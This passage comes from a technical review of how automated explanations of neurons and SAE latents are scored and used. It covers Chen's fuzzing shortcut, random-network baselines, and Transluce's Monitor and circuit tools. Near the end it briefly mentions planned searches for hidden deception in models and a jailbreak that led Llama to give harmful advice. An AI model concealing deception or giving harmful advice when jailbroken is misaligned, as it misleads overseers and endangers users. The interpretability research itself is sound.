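Vague wording is another problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". An explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food, or just the ingredients of pizza. A model that compares explanations with the query "pasta" will raise many false alarms if it interprets such wording broadly, and will miss neurons if it interprets it narrowly. Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, are less ambiguous and had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others.

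The simulation score did not distinguish better explanations from worse ones. Its correlation with F1 across 300 neurons was −0.1, which is compatible with no relationship. One reason is that the score penalizes overly broad explanations too little. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron is active only on "2000", but the explanation "year 2000 and 2001" can get a perfect score because random test excerpts hardly ever contain "2001".

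However, every neuron in the sample had scored at least 0.8. A correlation within such a narrow range is weak evidence about whether an explanation scoring 0.9 tends to be better than one scoring 0.2. The result suggests there is little point in ranking the thousand top-scoring neurons by score. It doesn't show how accurate the other 99.4% of explanations are, and anyone searching a whole model would mostly be reading those.

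### Whether the described neurons affect the output

A neuron can be active on years without the model using it to work with years. Huang and colleagues tested for use in what they call the intervention mode. They ran the model on two prompts from the same template, such as "The year after 2023 is" (the base, $b$) and "The year after 2000 is" (the source, $s$). They then ran it on the base again, but with the neuron's activation set to $z$, the value it had on the source. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. Writing $M$ for the model and $\tau$ for the part of the output that matters, the condition is

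$$\tau\bigl(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\bigr) = \tau\bigl(M(s)\bigr)$$

The measure of success is the share of prompt pairs for which this holds.

The team never found a task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so they swapped many at once for concepts such as numbers, verbs, locations and names. About 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the model's neurons, have explanations that mention these concepts. Each concept had two tasks, with 256 prompt pairs. For numbers, the tasks were converting units and comparing years. In each task, the researchers ranked neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. One ranking was random, and another used GPT-4's explanations and their scores. The third used no explanations and placed highest the neurons that were highly active on instances of the concept and not very active on other tokens.

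Neurons chosen by activation had far larger effects than neurons chosen by explanation. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had about the same effect as random ones. For numbers, they had a larger effect than random neurons, but still a far smaller one than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best-matching activations accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

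This comes close to the comparison that triage requires, because the lists were equally long, one competing method used no explanations, and the test of relevance was independent of both methods. The result is a strong argument for using activations to find the neurons that carry a known concept through a computation. However, the design favoured activations in two ways. The activation ranking used tokens from the test inputs, so it fitted the task exactly. Some concepts also appear in too few explanations to fill a list. Only 0.1% of explanations are about plurals, which is about six neurons in an average layer, but even the shortest list contained 1% of the neurons, so most of that list must have been neurons whose explanations don't mention plurals. Rarity can't explain the result for verbs, which 9% of the explanations mention.

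Bills and colleagues had already tried to take causal effect into account when scoring explanations. Their ablation score replaces the neuron's activation with the simulator's prediction while the model is running, and measures how much this disturbs the output. Let $f(x)$ be the normal output on an input $x$, $f_{s}(x)$ the output when the neuron takes the simulated value, and $f_{\mu}(x)$ the output when it takes its average value $\mu$ everywhere. If $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, the score is

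$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x D\bigl(f_{s}(x),\, f(x)\bigr)}{\sum_x D\bigl(f_{\mu}(x),\, f(x)\bigr)}$$

An explanation scores 1 if replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted values leaves the model's outputs unchanged, and 0 if it disturbs the outputs as much as using the neuron's average value would. If the average value disturbs the outputs by a total of 10 units and the predicted values disturb them by 9, the score is 0.1. Before making the replacement, researchers put the predicted values on the neuron's scale by multiplying them by one constant and adding another.

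Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, adapted the score to networks that classify images. For $D$, they replaced the original Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, with the absolute change in the model's loss. They also found the two scaling constants by optimization, which raises the scores noticeably. Explanations from earlier methods still averaged at most 0.022 on the neurons of a late layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, while the best explanations from their method averaged 0.073. They note that most of OpenAI's explanations for GPT-2 XL also scored very close to 0 on random excerpts.

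A rough calculation shows why these numbers are so low. If well-scaled predictions have a correlation of $r$ with the real activations, the remaining errors have a standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times that of the activations. If the disturbance is proportional to the size of the error, the ablation score should be about $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The best explanations for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.377, which would count as respectable for a neuron. The formula then gives a score of 0.074, almost exactly the measured value, which means that these explanations remove only about 7% of the disturbance. For the weakest methods, the formula gives less than half of what Oikarinen and Weng measured, perhaps because their averages include a few well-explained neurons.

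Oikarinen and Weng found that the correlation score predicts the ablation score well, so ranking explanations by either should give a similar order. The ablation score doesn't identify important neurons. Because $\alpha$ is a ratio, a neuron that hardly affects the output can score 1 if its activations are predictable. The denominator alone measures how much the neuron affects the output, and computing it doesn't require an explanation.

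### What the strongest activations leave out

The usual explainer uses only a neuron's top-activating examples. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect those examples account for. They set the activation of each ResNet-50 neuron to zero, one neuron at a time, on a validation set of 50,000 images and recorded the changes in accuracy and loss for each image. For each neuron, they then sorted the images from highest to lowest activation and added up the absolute changes in that order.

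| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 images contributes almost nine times as much to the effect as an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of it. Most of the effect comes from the thousands of images on which the neuron is moderately active. MILAN, an established method for describing vision neurons, bases its descriptions on 15 images per neuron.

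OpenAI's explainer was given an even smaller share of the data, but the figures may not apply to language models, where many neurons are inactive most of the time and their effect would be concentrated on fewer texts. Setting an activation to zero also removes the neuron's usual level, which later layers have adapted to, and this probably makes ordinary images seem more important.

The inputs that activate a neuron weakly often show different things from the inputs that activate it most, so an explanation based only on the top examples can miss them. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 is most active on images of snow and skiing, but it also responds, more weakly, to dog-like animals. Earlier methods describe only the snow, so someone searching their descriptions for neurons that respond to dogs would miss this one.

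Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead of with a single phrase. The explanation is a list of concepts $c_i$ with weights $w_i$, and it predicts the activation on an image $x$ as

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the concept is present. This probability comes either from labelled images or from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a phrase fits an image. To find the concepts, the method first fits a regression over the whole range of activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short list greedily. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights, adds the one that improves the prediction most, and stops at ten concepts or when the improvement becomes too small.

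On ResNet-50, this method reached an average correlation of 0.377 on held-out images, compared with 0.187 for the best earlier method. It also outperformed earlier methods on the four other networks in the study. The simulator was a larger SigLIP model, which might make the same errors as the SigLIP model that supplied the concepts, but the advantage persisted with a simulator from another model family.

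The main benefit for search is that a neuron can appear under several concepts. Neuron 136 would come up for both skiing and dogs, but its weights would rank it lower for dogs. Longer descriptions also match more queries, so a searcher might have to ignore concepts with small weights to limit false alarms. The method can only use concepts on its list (class labels, an existing set of visual concepts and 6,800 English nouns), so it can't reveal that a neuron tracks anything else.

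### Scores that take no reading

A score that ranks units by how well their explanations fit has to depend on the explanations. In the single-author October preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that much of the data behind current scores can be answered correctly without the explanations.

Fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether the right tokens are marked, is the clearest case of a test that can be passed without reading the explanation. Neuronpedia stores the results of many fuzzing runs for SAE latents of GPT-2 small. Its activating texts are 17 tokens long, cut to put the latent's strongest activation in the middle. Among 500 randomly chosen latents, 91.3% of the activating texts had their peak on the ninth token. The marks therefore nearly always include that token in activating texts and nearly always miss it in the others. Chen tried a rule that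 answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked and ignores both the explanation and the words. Over 1,001 stored runs, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring code and had to infer which version of the code was in use. If the marks in non-activating texts had instead fallen in random places, the rule would have scored 0.880, which is not reliably better than the judges. But another rule uses only the number of marked tokens, so the uncertainty about positions doesn't affect it. Non-activating texts averaged 3.6 marks and activating texts 1.9, and this rule scored 0.969.

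The judges may not have used either shortcut. Each judge saw only 16 texts where relying on the ninth token would have given the wrong answer, and the judges mostly got these right. It is harder to tell whether the number of marks influenced them, because they tended to be more accurate on latents for which counting marks worked well. Either way, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on these texts is not by itself evidence of a good explanation.

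OpenAI's neuron data has a similar weakness. The released files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. For a sample of 400 neurons, Chen predicted activity on every token of the first five excerpts and none anywhere else. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, which never saw the order of the excerpts, and Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data. But the result shows that a predictor can reach this correlation by knowing which excerpts are active, without knowing which tokens are.

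Chen accordingly splits the simulation score into two parts:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_b\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the averages. $B$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. Predicting each excerpt's true average for every token in it would score exactly $\sqrt{B}$, which was 0.288 on average for these neurons. An explanation that is right only about the topic can therefore easily outscore one that is right about the tokens but wrong about which excerpts are the most active. This may not matter much when searching for neurons by topic, but it does matter when searching for neurons with precise behaviour.

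The same paper contains some of the best evidence that low-scoring neuron explanations are worth reading. Chen gave the explanations and excerpts of the 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.197 with the real activations. When Chen shuffled the explanations, so that the model no longer had the right one for each neuron, the average fell to 0.017, and the real explanations did better for 334 of the 400 neurons. Most of these explanations would count as bad by OpenAI's standards, yet they evidently contain something specific to their neurons. (Jev's developer doesn't disclose its training data, which could include OpenAI's release.)

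Chen tested 49 of the SAE latents without the position shortcut, using 64-token windows cut from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from distinguishing tokens within a window. An open model with 8 billion parameters also depended on the explanations, scoring 0.194 with real ones and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

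For triage, the flaw in the data matters only if it puts units in the wrong order. Chen scored the 49 latents with Jev on both the stored texts and the natural ones. Scores were lower on natural text for 44 of them, and the average fell from 0.478 to 0.331, although the two sets of texts also differ in length and in their proportion of activating texts. The order changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets of scores. The scores on stored texts also had a rank correlation of 0.512 with the scores of the centre-token rule. Chen had decided in advance to count the flaw as harmful if this second correlation was reliably higher than the first. It wasn't, so Chen concludes that the test didn't show any harm to the ranking. The test didn't rule out harm either, because it used only one scorer, one autoencoder and 49 latents, and Chen didn't check whether it could have detected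 a partial reordering.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.732 means that about 77% of pairs of latents would be in the same order on both sets of texts, but only about half of the latents in the top tenth on one set would be in the top tenth on the other. Noise accounts for some of this disagreement, since it alone would have limited the rank correlation to about 0.9. A researcher could reasonably use such scores to set aside the worse half of the explanations, but they are much less reliable for picking out the best few. A cutoff such as 0.8 also has no fixed meaning across sets of texts.

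Choosing between explanations of the same latent, as best-of-$k$ selection does, is even harder. When about two explanations per latent were tested on ten windows, the better explanation differed between two halves of the same data for roughly a quarter to a third of the latents.

### Good explanations of uninteresting units

Even a perfect score would only show that a unit is predictable from a short description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They explained 100 latents from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In many cases, the latents of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The trained networks' advantage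 was clearer among the smallest models and shrank as the models grew.

The scores did have some meaning. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so the same word had a different vector each time. Explanations for this model's latents scored close to chance. A network with random weights still gives the same word the same vector each time, and some of its latents end up responding to a particular word. "The word 'stop'" can therefore be an accurate explanation for a latent in a network that has learned nothing.

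To tell such latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation, across its top-activating texts, that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but tended to stay low in random networks.

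Ranking units by entropy instead of explanation scores would require no explanations, but it would overlook the invented neuron from earlier, which responds to "stop" after a negation. With activations of 8 on "stop" and 1 on "at", its entropy is only half a bit, almost as low as for a neuron that responds to every "stop". A comparison with a token baseline would reveal that this neuron depends on context, but its entropy doesn't. High entropy alone isn't a good sign either, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. High entropy with a good explanation score is more promising, because it suggests that the unit responds to many different tokens for a reason that can be put into words.

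Explanations also seem to be slightly worse for the latents that are used most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 latents. They define a latent's dominance as its average share of the total activation on an input:

$$\bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}\right]$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$. To test an explanation, they gave a judge one text with low activation, one with medium activation and one with high activation, and had it put them in order. Guessing would succeed one time in six. For the most dominant quarter of latents the judge was right 61.8% of the time, and for the rest 64.1%. They call this hidden polysemanticity, because a plain average over latents conceals that the most heavily used ones are less likely to stand for a single concept.

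The difference is small and depends on the type of SAE. In BatchTopK SAEs, the judge did 5.9 percentage points worse on the most dominant quarter of latents than on the rest, while in two other designs it did slightly better on the dominant quarter. The judge did worse on dominant latents in about two-thirds of the SAEs. Sorting latents by score would therefore move the dominant ones down a little on average, which is a reason for caution but not a serious problem. Dominance also isn't the same as causal importance, and the study didn't include neurons.

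### Tests with known answers

All of these tests compare an explanation with activations whose true meaning nobody knows. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing puzzles about invented neurons, or by building functions to a specification and checking whether an explainer recovers the specification. FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann and colleagues that Chen cites, consists of functions with known descriptions.

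Features with known explanations can be used to test scoring methods as well as explainers. Zhang and Wang made 80 synthetic features and gave each a correct explanation and a corrupted one. The corrupted explanation swapped the inputs that activate the feature strongly with those that activate it moderately, so both explanations agreed on which inputs activate it at all. The correct explanation scored higher for all 80 features when a judge ranked three texts by activation, and for 67 when the test was to predict activations on a fixed scale, as in simulation. It scored higher for at most 22 on yes-or-no tests like detection and fuzzing, which don't take activation strength into account.

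This blind spot is fairly harmless for triage, because the feature would end up on the same lists with either explanation. It matters more if detection scores are used to choose which explanations a model learns from. The researchers also trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts. Dominant latents were again less likely to respond to only one concept. No language model judged this result, so the effect can't be a quirk of the judges.

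Explanation methods can also be tested on biological neurons whose responses are already known. Decades of recordings have established that neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges at particular angles and to patterns of particular fineness. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke et al., 2026) applied a method much like automated interpretability to 438 neurons from V1 of macaque monkeys and 205 from V4, a later visual area that scientists understand less well. The method produced the expected descriptions for V1 without any instructions about neuroscience. For V4, it described combinations of shape, colour and texture, such as a glossy, eye-like form.

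The team couldn't show a monkey a million pictures, so they used digital twins, which are neural networks trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds to an image. They ran 1.2 million images through the twins and kept the 15 predicted to activate each neuron most. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for these images and condensed them into a description of what the neuron responds to. For neurons with enough baseline activity, it also described what suppresses them, based on the 15 images predicted to activate them least.

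To check a description, the researchers had an image generator draw new pictures from it and ran them through the twin. They also rotated, scaled and shifted each picture to find the version with the strongest effect, and did the same with random pictures as a control.

| Area and description | Criterion | Pictures from descriptions | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, what activates | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
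| V4, what activates | above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, what activates | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, what suppresses | below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, what suppresses | below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The percentages are shares of neurons, and the percentiles refer to each neuron's responses to natural images. Descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons worked much less well, perhaps because such fine visual detail is hard to express in words.

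These descriptions appear far better than any for GPT-2 XL, but the criterion is easy to meet. The best picture generated for a neuron only needs a higher predicted response than 95% of natural images, while the 15 images used to write the description were in the top 0.00125%. Like other generation tests, this one doesn't penalize incomplete descriptions. The digital twins were used both to select the original images and to score the new ones, and Lad and colleagues didn't record any new responses from monkeys, so the descriptions could partly reflect peculiarities of the twins. Because 96% of neurons pass, the test is also of little use for ranking them. A harder control would use pictures generated from the descriptions of similar neurons.

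Generated examples may be more useful for weeding out individual errors. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to neurons in image classifiers. The method groups a neuron's top images into clusters, proposes concepts for each cluster, generates pictures of every concept and measures how often they strongly activate the neuron. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the proposed concepts included small round beards and curly, dense coats. Pictures of the coats activated the neuron 98% of the time and pictures of the beards only 26%, so the method could discard the beards. On ResNet-50, concepts that passed the whole procedure activated their neurons 86% of the time, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of that gain is automatic, because the paper measures success with the same kind of test that the method uses to reject concepts.

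Researchers who use explanations to search for neurons in a language model could run the same check on the results. If a query returns 5,000 neurons, a model can write ten short texts for each neuron based on its explanation, and the researchers can drop every neuron that stays inactive on all ten. Producing and testing these 50,000 texts takes little work compared with examining 5,000 neurons by hand. The check would remove many of the false alarms caused by wrong explanations, but it wouldn't recover neurons that the search missed.

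## Reports of neurons found by reading explanations

Researchers have used flawed explanations to help find neurons in several cases, in GPT-2 XL and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In most of these cases, though, they first used some measurement to rule out most of the neurons and read explanations only for the rest.

### Neurons that a token table can't predict

Sorting the explanations of 307,200 neurons by score turned up little, because OpenAI found most of the best-explained neurons dull. The team also found interesting neurons that GPT-4 misunderstood. GPT-4's explanations can hardly have led them to these neurons, so they must have noticed them some other way, perhaps by reading the texts that activated them most.

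According to the contributions list in the paper by Bills and colleagues, team members found a neuron that responds to breaks in a pattern, a "don't stop" neuron, and pairs of neurons that are active on the same token. The list gives a method only for the simile neurons, which came from the comparison with token baselines.

Such a baseline is a lookup table of the neuron's average activation on each token, as Atkinson and Feucht describe. Among all predictions that use only the current token, these averages have the smallest squared error. With enough data, their correlation with the real activations is

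$$r_{\text{table}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[a \mid t]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}}$$

where $a$ is the activation and $t$ is the token. The fraction is the share of the variation in activation that the token alone accounts for. An explanation that only names tokens can't do better than this, so one that clearly beats the table must contain something true about context.

Suppose a neuron is active on "like" only in similes, always with the same strength, and that a fifth of all occurrences of "like" are in similes. The table predicts the same value for every "like", so its correlation with the real activations is about $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45. Suppose also that a simulator given the explanation "'like' in similes" predicts activity on 80% of the similes and 5% of the other uses. Out of 1,000 occurrences it picks 200, 160 of them correctly, so its correlation is about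 0.8.

Suppose a second neuron is active on every "like". Its explanation and its table can both score close to 1. This neuron ranks above the simile neuron when sorted by explanation score, but below it when sorted by the difference between the two scores, which is roughly zero for this neuron and 0.35 for the simile neuron. The difference is therefore a better filter than the explanation score alone, at least for researchers who want neurons that do more than detect a token.

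It still depends on the explanation being specific. If GPT-4 had written "the word 'like'" for the simile neuron, the explanation's predictions would not have differed from the table's. That explanation might still have scored well, because simulation favours broad explanations, as EleutherAI points out.

The comparison also requires test texts that include uses of "like" outside similes. In top-activating excerpts, perhaps 95% of the occurrences of "like" would be in similes, so the table's correlation would be about 0.97 and the explanation could hardly do better. Random excerpts include the other uses but few similes, so researchers would need many excerpts.

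The table takes little compute to build because it requires no language model except the subject model. Researchers could compute its correlation for every neuron on a large corpus, set aside the neurons it predicts well, and run a simulator only on the rest. These would include neurons that respond to context, but also polysemantic neurons and neurons with no pattern that anyone can describe. Distinguishing among these three kinds still requires a good explanation or a person.

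Other tables test for other kinds of context. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which represents a neuron's behaviour as a graph of token patterns, compared its graphs with a table that stores each token's maximum activation instead of its average. Using maxima makes no difference for the simile neuron, since correlation ignores scale. But if the neuron were also active on every "resembles", a table of averages would predict five times as much activity for "resembles" as for "like", while a table of maxima would predict the same activity for both.

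A second table in *Neuron to Graph* also stores the five tokens before each token. Its predictions are precise, but it misses many activations because exact sequences of that length rarely recur. A table with one or two preceding tokens could probably predict the "don't stop" neuron fairly well, but it would do much worse on similes, which can be worded in many ways. Researchers could use tables with different numbers of preceding tokens to sort neurons by how much context it takes to predict them.

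The graphs captured neurons well in the first two layers and less well in later layers, where neurons behave in more complex ways on average. This fits OpenAI's finding that the best-explained neurons were mostly in early layers. A filter that removes neurons with simple token patterns would probably remove mostly neurons in early layers.

OpenAI's team also had ways to find neurons without explanations. The project's README, as mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, links to a list of neurons "sensitive to truncation", presumably neurons whose activation changes when the beginning of a text is missing. The release also contains connection strengths between neurons, which the team computed from the model's weights. If an earlier neuron $n_1$ writes the vector $w_{\text{out}}$ into the token's running vector, and a later neuron $n_2$ reads from it with the weights $w_{\text{in}}$, the strength is

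$$c(n_1, n_2) = \sum_j w_{\text{out},j}\; g_j\; w_{\text{in},j}$$

where $g_j$ is a fixed scaling factor of the later layer. Anyone who has found one interesting neuron can use these numbers to look for others that feed into it or depend on it. One team member found interesting connections between neurons, according to the list of contributions, and two others tested what happened when they ablated specific neurons. The README calls the descriptions in its lists of interesting neurons preliminary, so they are better treated as leads than as confirmed findings.

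### From a wrong answer to a cluster of neurons

Transluce, a non-profit research lab launched in October 2024, built Monitor, a tool that starts from a single puzzling answer by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model has 458,752 neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had generated several candidate explanations for each neuron and kept the one that scored best.

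Monitor can rank neurons by their activation on the user's prompt or by attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron contributed to a chosen part of the answer. It groups the top neurons that have similar explanations, so the user can read a few labels instead of a long list. Users can also search the explanations for a topic. They can then suppress or strengthen the neurons they find and see how the answer changes.

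In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk from December 2024, Steinhardt presented several puzzling behaviours that Transluce had investigated with Monitor, including Llama's judgement that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. A cluster of neurons about the Bible was active, and suppressing them led the model to the right answer. The neurons' explanations suggest a possible reason for the mistake, since chapter and verse numbers look like decimals and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Nobody would have got this idea from a list of high-attribution neuron numbers alone.

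However, correcting one answer is only weak evidence for the idea. The question has two possible answers, so any intervention that changes the model's answer will correct it. Other pairs of numbers would be a better test. If the model treats the numbers as verses, suppressing the Bible neurons should help with 9.8 and 9.11, where verse order and decimal order disagree, but make little difference to 9.3 and 9.5, where they agree. It should also help more than suppressing the same number of neurons with equally high attribution but explanations unrelated to the Bible.

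A user described a similar case in a comment on Transluce's announcement on the forum LessWrong. Llama answered the question "How many rs are in berry?" with zero. Monitor showed neuron clusters about currency and Indian cities, which makes sense because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. The user suppressed those neurons, and the model then correctly answered two.

The explanation "Indian cities" shows that an explanation can be useful without being precise. It has nothing to do with counting letters and may not describe those neurons very accurately, but together with "currency" it pointed to a misreading of the question that the user could address.

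The user reported only this one prompt and no controls, so the result could have other causes. Two is a common answer to questions about repeated letters, and a model with some of its neurons suppressed might answer "two" for any word. Asking how many rs are in "apple" would test this. Another test would be to ask about "the letter r" with no neurons suppressed. If the model was confusing "rs" with rupees, the new wording alone should correct the answer.

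Transluce planned to let users search for situations in which neurons or other units related to deception are active but the output shows no deception. Such a search would rely on the explanations much more than the cases about decimals and letters did. In those cases, the user knew where to look because the model had given a wrong answer, and needed explanations only for the neurons active on one short prompt. A search for hidden deception would have no wrong answer to start from, and every neuron whose explanation mentions deception by mistake would add false alarms.

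### Circuits traced by attribution and read through explanations

Transluce's later work shows more clearly which parts of the task rely on measurement and which on reading. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits, small sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour. Earlier researchers had mostly built circuits from SAE latents or similar units because they assumed that a circuit made of neurons would need too many of them.

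To find the neurons in a circuit, the researchers need an attribution score for each neuron. They begin with a number $m$ that represents the model's output, such as the sum of its five highest logits (the scores from which the model computes the probabilities of possible next tokens). The attribution of a neuron with activation $v$ on the input $x$ is

$$A_v(x) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

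A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3 gets an attribution of 0.6. The slope would normally be unreliable because the model is far from linear. So for this calculation the researchers hold some quantities, such as the attention weights, at their values on this input, which makes the rest of the model behave almost linearly. One backward pass then gives the slopes for all neurons. They call this method RelP.

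They tested the selected neurons without using any explanations. The task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", and $m$ was the difference between the logits of the correct form and the wrong one. They kept the neurons with the highest attribution, set all others to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct form remained:

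$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average activation. If the full model prefers the correct form by 4, the circuit by 3.8 and the fully averaged model by 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. On held-out sentences, about 200 neurons of the Llama 3.1 8B base model were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which is about the same as the number of SAE latents needed. This is good evidence that attribution finds neurons that matter to the output, regardless of how good their explanations are.

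Arora and colleagues used explanations to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits, apart from 12 excluded by hand, which left 257. They then read the explanations, picked 23 neurons whose explanations were particularly meaningful, and sorted these neurons into six groups.

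| Group | Neurons | What the explanations mention | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | capitals in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | the word "state" in English and other languages; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | all include the word "capital" | Yes |
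| Say Austin | 3 | for one of them, words ending in "un" | Yes |

The researchers checked the groups by steering them, which means multiplying the activations of all neurons in a group by a constant $\alpha$ between −4 and 4. Steering most groups changed the answer, which isn't surprising because the researchers had selected all these neurons for high attribution. The way the answer changed is better evidence that the explanations were informative. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. That seems hard to predict from attribution scores alone. However, the researchers had some freedom to find what they were looking for, because they chose a suitable $\alpha$ for each group and knew which groups to expect from an earlier study that had found the same six in a different model.

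The explanations in the table show how much imprecision a reader can tolerate. One of the two Dallas neurons has an explanation that is mostly about Houston, but a reader who knows the neuron contributed to an answer about Dallas can guess that it responds to large cities in Texas. Without that context, the explanation would have been much less useful. A search for neurons about Dallas could easily have missed it, and no sensible search for neurons about Austin would have returned one about words ending in "un".

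The researchers followed up on one neuron from the group "say a capital", number 8079 in layer 23. According to its explanation, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They scaled its activation by factors between 0 and 2 on a set of 50 similar questions. On most of them, steering this neuron alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

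Neuron 8079 is the best-supported case so far of a neuron with a useful explanation, because the explanation was checked on many prompts besides the one that suggested it. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found no task in GPT-2 XL for which changing a single neuron was enough. Their test was harder, though, because the model had to give the specific answer that belonged to another prompt, whereas steering neuron 8079 only stops the model from taking the last step from the state to its capital.

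A circuit of 257 neurons is still a lot to read for one short question. ADAG, a tool whose code Arora and Wu share in *TransluceAI/circuits*, automates the reading. It traces attributions over a set of prompts and groups neurons that have similar patterns of activation and contribution. A language model then explains each group, using the inputs that drive it and the outputs it promotes, and condenses the explanation into a short label. Users can test the groups by steering them. With this method, Transluce found groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) in which the model gave harmful advice.

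In ADAG, explanations play no part in selecting or grouping neurons. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (ICML 2026), a language model groups the units in a circuit using their individual explanations. On two-step questions about capitals like the one about Dallas, this method recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Most case reports don't include a success rate. However, the intermediate step was known in advance, and attribution had again selected the units before the language model received any explanations.

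In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues go further and have AI agents answer questions about a model, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant cues. The agents move through the circuit from one transcoder feature to the next. These features resemble SAE latents but are trained to reproduce what an MLP block computes, so the results don't directly carry over to neurons.

### Unreported failures and the share of the explanations

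Hardly any of these reports include the searches that failed. The user who fixed the letter-counting error at least mentioned working on such errors with SAEs for some time before "finally" succeeding with Monitor. If 200 people each investigated one strange answer and 5% of them found a convincing cluster of neurons, readers would see ten impressive reports and have no way of knowing about the other 190 attempts.

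The same problem can occur within a single search. Suppose a user suppresses ten clusters one after another, and each has a 10% chance of correcting the answer for reasons unrelated to its explanation. The chance that at least one corrects it is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The user could then probably think of a story that connects that cluster's label to the mistake. A report is more convincing if the user wrote down the expected effect before suppressing anything, or if the effect also appears on new prompts, as it did for neuron 8079.

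It is also hard to judge from a success how much the explanations contributed. In the Dallas case, attribution narrowed 458,752 neurons to 257, a factor of almost 1,800, and reading the explanations narrowed those to 23, a factor of 11. With only 257 neurons left, the researchers could have managed without explanations. Steering each neuron at nine different strengths takes about 2,300 short runs of the model, which requires little compute, and would have shown directly which neurons make the model stop at "Texas".

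Reading explanations has a clearer advantage when a behaviour depends on several neurons together. There are about 178 million ways to choose four neurons out of 257, too many to test each combination by steering. A researcher can instead choose four whose explanations share the word "capital". But grouping neurons by their patterns of activation and contribution, as ADAG does, might identify the same four.

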